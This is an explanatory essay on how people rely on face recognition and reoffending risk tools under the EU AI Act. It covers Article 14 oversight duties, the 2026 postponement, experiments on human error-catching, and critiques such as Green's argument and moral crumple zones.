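# How people rely on algorithmic advice in high-risk decisions under the EU AI Act: face recognition and the prediction of reoffending

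## What the AI Act calls high-risk, and what it means to rely on a system

A decision support system is software that gives a recommendation or a score to a person who makes the final decision. Police forces use such systems to identify people in photographs, and courts, probation services and prisons use them to estimate whether somebody will commit another offence. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers both uses. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and classes many face recognition and reoffending tools as "high-risk", which means authorities may use them on certain conditions. One condition is that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it runs. It is a contested empirical question whether people actually catch the software's mistakes.

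A detective might submit a still from a shop's security camera to a face recognition system, which compares it with the force's arrest photographs and returns a list of faces, each with a score for how closely it resembles the still. The man at the top has a score of 0.83. The detective compares his photograph with the still and has to decide whether they show the same man. If she decides that they do, officers may arrest him.

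A psychologist in a Catalan prison is writing a report on a prisoner's request for temporary leave. She has filled in a standard list of risk factors, and the software has rated his risk of violent reoffending as high. She has worked with him for two years and thinks the rating is too severe. She can record a lower one, but will have to answer for it if he hurts somebody. Both women make the final judgement, and both see the software's result before making it.

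### How the tools produce a score

Face recognition software finds the face in an image and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person yield similar lists and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. The software computes a similarity score from two such lists and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Barcelona, reports experiments on both face recognition and the prediction of reoffending. In the face recognition study, the further a score was from 0.5, the more confident the system was. Some of the software's errors had scores close to 0.5, where a user who understood the scale could have expected mistakes. The chance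 that two photographs show the same man depends on the software, the quality of the images and how many faces the software searched to find him, so a similarity of 0.83 does not mean an 83 per cent chance, though it is easy to read it that way.

Comparing an image with more faces makes false matches more likely. A false match is a result that wrongly indicates that two images show the same person. In one-to-one face matching, the software or the person judges a single pair, so there is one opportunity for a false match. In a face search, the software compares one image with every image in a database or watchlist. If each comparison with a stranger has probability *f* of yielding a false match, a search through *N* strangers yields *f* × *N* false matches on average. If the comparisons are also independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. For example, if *f*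 is one in a million and the database holds a million strangers' faces, a search yields one false match on average and has a 63 per cent chance of yielding at least one.

A higher threshold lowers *f* but causes more missed matches. Some investigative systems have no threshold and return a fixed number of the closest faces. They return candidates even when the person in the picture is not in the database, and then every candidate is wrong. These candidates are the innocent people on file whom the software rates most similar to the culprit, so they are hard for a detective to reject.

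A risk assessment tool uses information from a form to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. COMPAS is a commercial product that American courts and correctional agencies use. It draws on criminal records and a questionnaire to produce scores from 1 to 10 that rank a person against a reference group. RisCanvi, which the Catalan prison service introduced in 2009, asks staff to rate prisoners on factors such as their history of violence and their disciplinary record. Estévez Almenzar gave participants in her reoffending experiments the 23 items that RisCanvi uses to predict violent reoffending. These tools typically weight each factor, add up the weighted answers, convert the sum into a probability and group the probabilities into bands such as low, medium and high.

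Researchers usually evaluate a risk tool by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't reflect the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among all cases.

When few people reoffend, most of a tool's flags can be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 released prisoners go on to reoffend violently, and that a tool flags 70 of them and 270 of the other 900. Of the 340 people flagged, 270 (79 per cent) will not reoffend violently. The tool classifies 700 people correctly, whereas a rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly but be useless, because it would identify no reoffenders. A psychologist who rejected every flag would be right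 about four times in five, but would miss the 70 violent reoffenders the tool had found. Deciding how far she should follow the tool therefore requires a judgement about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, as well as a count of correct answers.

Base rates differ even more sharply in face recognition. In Estévez Almenzar's face recognition study, 327 of the 543 pairs of photographs (60 per cent) showed the same person. In a search through a million arrest photographs, at most a handful show the person being sought.

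### Which tools fall into the high-risk class

Annex III of the Act names eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk, and within each area a closed list of uses. The relevant areas here are biometrics, law enforcement and the administration of justice. A system falls under Annex III if its provider, the company or body that develops it and puts it on the market, intends it for one of the listed uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls under Annex III, because it cannot alter what the system is for. The duty of human oversight follows from the classification. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a preprint by the head of a compliance firm, takes the draft to mean that a system stays high-risk if the person cannot in practice overturn its output.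 But under the draft, a tool for scoring prisoners stays high-risk even if the psychologist overturns its scores every week.

Point 1(a) of the annex covers "remote biometric identification systems". The Act defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The detective's search fits that definition. The same point excludes biometric verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as those that let someone unlock a phone or open an office door with their face.

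One-to-one verification is therefore outside the high-risk biometric category, but this exclusion presupposes that somebody claims an identity. When a police laboratory compares a camera still with the photograph of one named suspect, the suspect is not claiming an identity, so the exclusion does not fit. The main category hardly fits either, since there is no database to search. Such a tool might instead fall under law enforcement, where the annex also lists systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, but the wording leaves this open. This matters for reading the research, because many experiments on face recognition show people isolated pairs of faces, while the clearly high-risk use is searching a database. Those experiments do resemble the last step of a search, when an officer compares one candidate with the original image.

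The Act lists reoffending tools under law enforcement, in point 6(d). This point covers systems that law enforcement authorities, or others on their behalf, use to assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, where the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. On the wording of Article 3(45), a prison service is a law enforcement authority, because the definition includes any public authority competent for "the execution of criminal penalties", and running prisons is a clear example of that. Private contractors' systems can be covered too, because the European Commission treats a company as acting on an authority's behalf when the authority has delegated the activity to it.

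A separate point, 8(a), covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a concrete case. This would plausibly include a reoffending score that a court consults before deciding on release, though point 8(a) does not mention reoffending. The Act does not apply to COMPAS as long as only American courts use it. COMPAS matters in Europe chiefly because so much of the research is about it.

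The AI Act bans some predictions of crime instead of classing them as high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that rely solely on profiling, or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics, to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts.

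Whether the ban applies depends on the word "solely". A program that rated people as future criminals from their address, debts and nationality would be banned. A prison tool that takes account of convictions and recorded conduct, and that trained staff fill in and review, looks like the high-risk case in point 6(d). The preamble to the Act mentions human assessment among the things that separate acceptable from unacceptable prediction. Human involvement therefore has some bearing on whether a system is banned or high-risk, but almost none on whether it is high-risk or unregulated.

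"Almost none", because there is one way out of the class. Under Article 6(3) a provider may declare a listed system not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
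- it performs a task that is merely preparatory to an assessment.

The provider judges for itself whether a listed system meets a condition for exemption from high-risk status, but the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. Under its draft, software that attaches a score or ranking to its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and software that produces a specific recommendation on a case does more than prepare the case. That reasoning would seem to rule out an exemption for face search, which ranks people by resemblance. A simpler rule applies to reoffending tools. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions, and a score for the likelihood of violence is profiling on any ordinary reading. A vendor also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting the product into harmless-looking modules, since the Commission assesses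 the combined configuration as one system.

An older risk tool might also fall outside the Act because it isn't an "AI system". The Act applies only to such systems, which must infer from their input how to generate an output, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A checklist with points set by hand probably doesn't qualify. A model with weights estimated from past cases is much more likely to qualify, but the boundary is unclear, and several tools in use across Europe were designed decades ago.

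### What oversight requires

Providers of high-risk systems must meet seven sets of requirements, in Articles 9 to 15. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists them as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Under Article 14(4), those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, disregard or reverse its recommendation in a particular case, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying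 or over-relying" on the output. Legal scholars have doubted whether a provider can build awareness of a bias into a system.

The Act has an extra safeguard for face search that does not apply to reoffending scores. Under Article 14(5), the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, may not act or make a decision on the basis of an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, however, Union or national law may set this requirement aside as disproportionate. The provision also does not prevent both people from seeing the similarity score or ranking before they look at the faces, which could lead them to make the same error.

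Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, who use the system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep its logs. Police who use a system to search recorded footage in a criminal investigation also need judicial or administrative authorisation, except when first identifying a potential suspect. They may not rely solely on the search result for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

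Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions a person can hold in a decision process, which helps clarify what "oversight" could mean in the two opening cases. A person is "in the loop" when the process cannot produce a decision without them, and "on the loop" when it runs by itself but they can change or stop it. If officers may not act on a candidate until the detective confirms the match, she is in the loop. The psychologist is on the loop if the computed risk level goes on file by default unless she changes it. A mandatory signature puts a person in the loop even if signing has become routine. Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the legal sense requires more than holding either position, because the overseer also needs the preparation and real capacity to intervene well.

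### What applies in October 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

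In practice, the rules may apply even later to police forces and prison services. High-risk systems already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 come under the regulation only if their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A prison service that keeps its present risk tool unchanged could therefore lawfully use it for almost four more years without meeting Article 14.

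Article 5's bans, including the one on predicting crime solely from profiling, have applied since 2 February 2025. It also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public spaces, with exceptions for serious crimes such as terrorism. Article 4, on AI literacy, also applies, though its requirement has been softer since July. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council added that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

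The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and opened a consultation that was to close on 23 June. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the deadline was extended to 23 July and that final guidelines were promised by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early October. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the package, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so even the final guidelines will not be binding.

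### Reliance, and how it goes wrong

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's decisions follow the system's advice. A detective who tells an interviewer that she distrusts the software but confirms nine of its ten top candidates still relies on it heavily. If her final decision differs from the recommendation, she has overridden it. A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes.

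| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct override |

Whether a high rate of agreement with the system is good therefore depends on how often the system is right. A person who always agrees will make few mistakes if the software is right 99 times in 100, but will be wrong half the time if the software is right only half the time. An employer or a legislator would want a person who follows good advice and rejects bad advice, which requires some way of telling them apart.

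Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. It is a cause of overreliance, but each can occur without the other. A detective who studies a difficult pair of face images for ten minutes and then wrongly agrees with the software has overrelied, even though she checked as well as anyone could. A colleague who clicks "confirm" without looking when the software is right shows automation bias but has not overrelied. Article 14 does not separate the two, since it describes automation bias as "automatically relying or over-relying". The result matters most to the person under arrest, but the distinction is important for anyone who trains staff, because telling people to check more carefully can help only if they were not checking enough.

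A person can also agree with a system without relying on it, if they would have given the same answer unaided. To account for this, Estévez Almenzar had participants answer, see the system's suggestion, and then answer again. She could then subtract their accuracy before the advice from their accuracy after it. A positive difference means that the advice helped on average. A difference near zero is ambiguous, because participants may have ignored the system or changed as many answers for the better as for the worse. She therefore also reported how often the system's influence was positive, neutral or negative.

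This method differs from practice because it collects a person's own answer before showing the system's advice. The detective in the opening example gives no such answer, and she first sees the suspect's face at the top of a list. Baum and Laux point out that the value of a human check often depends on whether the person forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it. An experiment that collects an independent answer first therefore tests the more favourable condition. Much other research on reliance is even further from practice because it uses artificial tasks, such as guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar.

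Reliance also has legal consequences. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. This can apply even when a person formally has the final say.

The table also fits face recognition better than the prediction of reoffending, because it needs a ground truth, the correct answer against which to score a decision. Two photographs either show the same man or they do not, and this is already settled when the detective compares them, even if nobody can establish it at the time. A forecast of reoffending has no such answer on the day of the decision. If a tool gives a prisoner a 30 per cent chance of violent reoffending and he does reoffend, the tool has not made an error as it would with a false match, because about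 three in ten prisoners with that score are expected to reoffend. Researchers therefore use old cases with known outcomes and treat "high risk" as right if the person reoffended. This convention is workable, but it counts some sensible advice as wrong and some poor advice as right. It can also be applied only to people who were released, because nobody can observe whether a man who stayed in prison would have hurt someone outside it.

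## The case that a person with the final say makes these systems safer

Defenders of human oversight argue that people and machines make mistakes on different cases, that a person can use facts the software didn't have, and that someone must be accountable for the decision.

The claim that human reviewers catch errors can hold even if people are less accurate than the system overall. Suppose a system wrongly matches 100 pairs of strangers. A reviewer who accepts only 5 of those pairs removes 95 false matches, even if the system is better than she is with faces in general. A reviewer who finds the same pairs confusing and accepts 90 of them removes only 10, however good she is with other faces. The relevant figure is therefore the reviewer's error rate on the cases the system got wrong.

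Extra facts can help in both of the opening cases. The detective may know that the man at the top of her list was in hospital on the day of the robbery, or she may notice a tattoo in the still. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, point out that people can use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. The psychologist may know that a prisoner has become too ill to attack anybody, while his score still reflects his record. It is harder to establish how often such knowledge improves a decision. The psychology magazine In-Mind, in *Human oversight of AI*, cites research in which people saw humans as better than AI at considering individual circumstances, but that is evidence only about what people believe.

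A different sort of reason for keeping a person in charge is that she can be held responsible. A court can question the officer who confirmed a match, and her superiors can discipline her, but nobody can do either to a neural network. This would justify keeping her in charge even if she never corrected an error, but it would not show that she made the system safer, which is what Article 14 expects of her.

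### Where people and machines go wrong

Estévez Almenzar tested the claim that people and machines make different errors in the fourth chapter of her 2025 thesis. A shorter version appeared as Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo's *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (2025). She ran two face recognition models, LightCNN from 2018 and IR50 with a training method from 2019, on pairs of photographs from a test set of 600 people, balanced by sex and ethnicity. For each pair she averaged the two models' similarity scores to get a single machine answer, which was right for 93.5 per cent of the pairs.

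Showing every pair to people would have cost too much, so she chose all 363 pairs that the machines had got wrong (126 false matches and 237 missed matches) and a sample of 180 that they had got right. Three people recruited online judged each of these 543 pairs, choosing one of five answers from "No" to "Yes". She treated the average of their answers as the human judgement.

These panels of three wrongly accepted only 6 of the machines' 126 false matches (4.8 per cent). They did much worse on the 327 pairs that showed the same person, rejecting about 30 per cent of them. The machines had also missed most of those 327 pairs, and the panels' errors were concentrated among the pairs the machines had missed. People and machines therefore tended to miss the same genuine matches, but made different errors when the photographs showed different people. For a person facing arrest, a false match is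 the dangerous error, so this result supports the case for human oversight.

This seems to be partly because the models confused people whom hardly any human would mix up. Participants rejected the models' false matches with more confidence when the two people seemed to differ in gender expression or ethnic appearance. A reviewer would lose that advantage if better software stopped making such errors.

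The 4.8 per cent is also the error rate of a panel of three people, not of one person. On the pairs the machines got wrong, the panel's members agreed with one another no more often than chance, so the answer depended on who was asked. A detective working alone would probably accept more than 6 of the 126. But the participants were ordinary internet users who spent about five minutes on ten pairs, and police forces can employ more skilled people and give them more time.

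### Choosing which cases to review

If people can correct many of the machines' errors, the next problem is to find those errors without checking everything. Estévez Almenzar simulated a review in which the software works faster than the people, so that its answers wait in a queue:

1. The models judge every pair and put their answers in the queue.
2. Pairs with similarity scores closest to 0.5, where the models were least certain, move to the front.
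3. Pairs on which the two models disagree move further forward. People corrected an error more readily when only one model had made it, especially if the pair showed the same person.
4. People judge the pairs from the front until the budget runs out, and their answer replaces the machines'.

Reviewing pairs in this order raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, equivalent to correcting 148 pairs, with 10 per cent of the effort of a full review. The same effort without the ordering raised it by 0.4 points, or 27 pairs. The machines were wrong on roughly one pair in fifteen, so people who reviewed the pairs unordered spent nearly all their time on answers that were already correct.

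Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues acknowledge that they gave both kinds of error equal weight. That probably understates the benefit in police work, because 98 of the 148 corrections were of false matches, more than three quarters of all the false matches the machines had made. The other 50 were of missed matches, about a fifth of the machines' missed matches.

Under this strategy, a false match with a score of 0.95 goes to the back of the queue and may never be reviewed. That may be tolerable when an agency is cleaning up a large archive of photographs. But a police force that wants to act on a face search cannot leave such a match unchecked, because the AI Act by default requires two people to confirm every identification, whatever its score. Ordering the cases could still help the force decide which ones deserve a longer look or a third opinion.

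### Independent judgement and advice on the screen

The participants in this comparison never saw the machines' answers. Their results therefore show which errors an independent reviewer could catch, but not which errors a detective does catch after seeing the face the software ranked first.

An organisation could have people and algorithms judge separately and then combine the results. Phillips, Yates and colleagues did this in 2018 in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. According to Estévez Almenzar's summary, the combination was much more accurate than either alone. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Phillips and others as further work of this kind. But nobody has the final say in this arrangement, because the examiner's opinion is one input to a formula. The 2018 finding therefore supports asking for a human opinion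 more than it supports letting a person overrule the software.

An experiment that showed participants the advice from the start provides better evidence for giving a person the final say. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, truck and clock. For 192 pictures, participants saw the categories an AI classifier rated most likely, with darker shading for higher confidence. They sorted the other 64 without AI advice. Each participant had one of three classifiers, trained to be less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

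Participants were more accurate with help from any of the three classifiers, including the one that was less accurate than they were. To find the highest possible score, the researchers counted a picture as solvable if either the person or the classifier could get it right. Participants came close to that score, which they could have reached only by knowing every time whether to trust themselves or the classifier. They also did better than the weakest classifier, which would have been impossible if they had always followed it. With the other two, their accuracy was closer to the classifier's own, so the evidence that they were using their own judgement is less clear.

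Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations for this success. People are expert at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. Participants had to state their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think about it. They also learned the correct answer after every picture, so they could work out when the classifier was reliable.

Little of this applies to the detective or the psychologist. Comparing strangers' faces is much harder than telling a dog from a truck. The detective may wait months to learn that a match was wrong, and the psychologist will never learn what a man kept in prison would have done if released. Both could easily enter their confidence into the software, but that would meet only one of the three conditions. The researchers name the low stakes of their task as a key limitation. When Estévez Almenzar later showed people a machine's answers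 about faces and reoffending, inaccurate advice misled them more on hard cases than on easy ones.

### What accurate software leaves to the reviewer

The two models in the comparison were also old by the time the thesis appeared. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023) reports that error rates on photographs like those taken at arrest halved every two years between 1993 and 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produces the standard measurements by testing algorithms that developers submit. Edakoth and colleagues, citing NIST's one-to-one results of March 2026, say that modern algorithms can miss fewer than 1 per cent of genuine matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers. These figures are for images typical of government use, so they are not directly comparable with the 93.5 per cent above.

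Face search has improved as well. In February 2023 the best algorithm in NIST's test on a database of 12 million arrest photographs was right 99.88 per cent of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Its developer, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), now claims first place in NIST's latest test on a database of that size, and over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. This is the company's own account of its results, though NIST ran the tests.

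In a face search with a threshold, a reviewer can reject false matches but cannot correct misses. NIST counts a search as a miss when the right person is in the database but does not appear on the list with a score at or above the threshold. The detective cannot pick out a man who is not on the list. In the thesis, people could correct missed matches only because every pair went into the queue, including those the software had rejected.

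Searches of larger databases produce more false matches, so their operators need stricter thresholds, and the strangers who pass a stricter threshold look more like the culprit. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained people false matches from four commercial algorithms, mixed with genuine matches, without any information about the algorithm's answer. People accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the loosest settings, where an algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They accepted 21 per cent of those from the strictest settings, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

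Strict thresholds are still much safer. Among a million pairs of strangers, an algorithm that errs once in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5 per cent of them leave about 85. An algorithm that errs once in 100,000 produces 10 false matches, and reviewers who accept 21 per cent leave about 2. Reviewers remove most of the errors in both cases, which supports the case for human review, but nearly all of the improvement from 85 to 2 comes from the software.

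Review can also reject correct matches. The same 801 people recognised only 67 per cent of the genuine matches, so requiring them to confirm each one would have discarded a third of the correct results. The researchers had deliberately picked difficult pairs, and three quarters of the pairs showed strangers, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". The loss in ordinary work could well be smaller, but it would still matter to a victim whose attacker the software had correctly identified.

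Skilled reviewers match faces more accurately than untrained people. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared students with trained forensic examiners and with seven "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. On difficult single pairs of faces, the students scored 82 per cent, the examiners 90 and the super-recognizers 97. On a test modelled on the candidate lists that passport officers review, which is closer to the detective's task, the scores fell to 46, 69 and 76 per cent. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that both specialist groups had some insight into their own accuracy, which helps a reviewer know when to overrule a machine.

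These accuracy figures for current algorithms depend on good photographs. Edakoth and colleagues used evenly lit, front-facing portraits and expect images in the field to be worse. A blurred still from a shop camera makes the software more likely to err, but it also gives the detective less to go on, so it is unclear how many of the extra errors she could catch. Poor images do not affect what she knows from other sources, such as that a suspect has an identical twin or was in a cell on the night of the robbery. Even software that compared faces perfectly would lack this information.

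## The case that human oversight gives false assurance

In Estévez Almenzar's and Edakoth's experiments, the people who caught most of the false matches never saw the software's answer, and nobody was waiting for them to approve an arrest. Critics of human oversight doubt that officials do as well at work. They also argue that requiring officials to try to catch false matches can itself cause harm, because everyone else then assumes that somebody is checking.

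### Green's argument

Green (2021) made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, while the AI Act was still a draft. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Some stress that the official keeps her discretion, and others require her involvement to be "meaningful", which is closest to what Article 14 now demands. His argument against them runs as follows:

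1. Governments use error-prone algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, and they also override right advice.
3. The condition therefore leaves the tools' faults in place.
4. It nevertheless makes the tools look safe, so agencies adopt some that they would otherwise struggle to justify.
5. When a tool does harm, its maker and the agency can blame the person who had the final say.

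Green draws on two American cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges keep using COMPAS scores at sentencing. The court knew of doubts about the tool but relied on judges to weigh the scores properly, and it ordered that they receive written warnings about the tool's limits. In Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work for a wrongful arrest that followed a face recognition search.

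The argument depends mostly on the second step, for which Green had only the evidence available by 2021. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that points the same way, a 2024 analysis of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. There were losses in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was more accurate than the people.

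That result is weaker support for Green than it looks, because it concerns overall accuracy. Suppose software gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and a reviewer corrects 5 of those but overturns 8 of the 90 right answers. Errors rise from 10 to 13, even though she has caught half of the software's mistakes. If the 5 were false matches and the 8 were genuine ones, she has cleared 5 innocent people and may have let 8 culprits go.

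Green proposes a two-stage process before a government agency adopts an algorithm. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that its planned oversight will work. Second, it must submit that justification to democratic public review, and may adopt the tool only with approval. Green calls it an "open empirical question" how far oversight can improve, and he does not conclude that governments should remove the person and let the algorithm decide.

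Under such a rule, a prison service might have to test whether psychologists fix more errors in its risk ratings than they introduce. If they didn't, it would have to find a better form of oversight or do without the tool. These trials cost money. Staff who know researchers are watching may also check more carefully than they will two years later, so a failed trial would be more informative than a successful one.

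### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and wrote much less about the control room's design, or about the managers who had skimped on valve tests and kept the reactor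 running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the blame stopped with them. She chose famous accidents to explain an idea, so her cases cannot show how often this happens.

The idea applies easily to the detective. The vendor designed the similarity score, and her force decides how many candidates she sees and how many searches she must complete each shift. But if she confirms the wrong man, her name is on the form. Defenders of human oversight value having someone who can answer for the decision, but she can fairly answer for a mistake only to the extent that she could have avoided it. This objection applies even if she catches most of the software's errors, so it would still hold if Green's second step proved too pessimistic.

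Wilson and colleagues are concerned with how people talk about oversight. They say a vendor "humanwashes" a product by advertising a "human in the loop" without explaining what that human does or achieves. They compare this to greenwashing, where a company makes its products sound kinder to the environment than they are. The phrase "human in the loop" makes sense in robotics, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back, so there is a loop for a person to join. A risk assessment tool takes in information and produces a score, but need not send anything back. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means only being kept informed, which suggests that the person will not usually need to act.

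They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the human is involved while the system learns or while it makes decisions. If she is involved while it makes decisions, they suggest asking what difference she makes and whether there is evidence for it. A human with no evident effect on decisions is a likely sign of humanwashing.

The law can reward this kind of labelling. Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues see this as an incentive to claim human involvement. The label also seems to persuade people. In-Mind describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risk.

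### Automation bias as a legal duty

Article 14 at least acknowledges that the overseer may fail. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias and not, for example, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

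The Act expressly requires only the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises where the deployer's staff use the system. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and the choice of staff, all of which can affect how far people over-rely on a system. Article 26, on deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this article should be read together with the provider's duty, so that a police force must also deal with the causes it controls. They call this reading plausible, but no court will have tested it before the duties apply.

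Awareness is also a weak requirement. A provider might try to comply by adding a warning about over-reliance to the manual. A detective with forty searches to finish that day can remember the warning and still confirm matches too quickly. Halving her workload might help more, but it would not make her more aware of the bias, so the wording does not clearly require it. Laux and Ruschemeier find a stronger duty elsewhere in Article 14, which says that oversight must be effective. They argue that the measures must therefore make the bias less likely.

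Measures against automation bias can lead people to reject correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may treat this as the lesser error, since it leaves the decision in human hands. Distrust of the software can help an innocent man whom it has matched to a robbery, but it can harm a prisoner correctly rated as low risk if a wary psychologist raises the rating.

A breach of the duty could bring a substantial fine, but it would be hard to prove. One wrong decision is weak evidence of a breach, because careful people make mistakes too. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments that cover many decisions, and recreating a police unit's work as an experiment would probably be too expensive for a court case. There is no standard test for automation bias, and researchers still dispute how well even the Implicit Association Test, a well-known measure of unconscious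 bias, predicts behaviour.

A court would also need to know which decisions were wrong. An alibi may expose a false match, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a judicial decision has no correct answer outside the legal procedure, and that one procedure can be checked only by another. They expect the evidence to come mainly from experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including what the overseers were told and how long they spent on each decision. An expert could cite, for example, system logs showing that an officer had confirmed ninety matches at five seconds each.

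Laux and Ruschemeier also identify a gap that resembles Green's fourth step. The Act exempts systems from the high-risk class if they are not meant to influence a finished human assessment without proper review. Such a system may still sway the person making the assessment through automation bias, yet Article 14 does not apply to it. The gap matters little for reoffending scores, because the exemption does not cover profiling.

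They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, for both providers and deployers. They say that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, which is close to the first stage of Green's proposal, but they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost.

### Presence and effectiveness

Green's criticism is most damaging to rules that require only that a person take part. Baum and Laux think Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, is such a rule, and that someone who approves everything without thinking could satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the person to be effective. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and whose position allows her to reduce its risks substantially. A detective who confirms every top candidate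 isn't an overseer in this sense, even though the process requires her confirmation. A police force with no other oversight would be breaking the Act.

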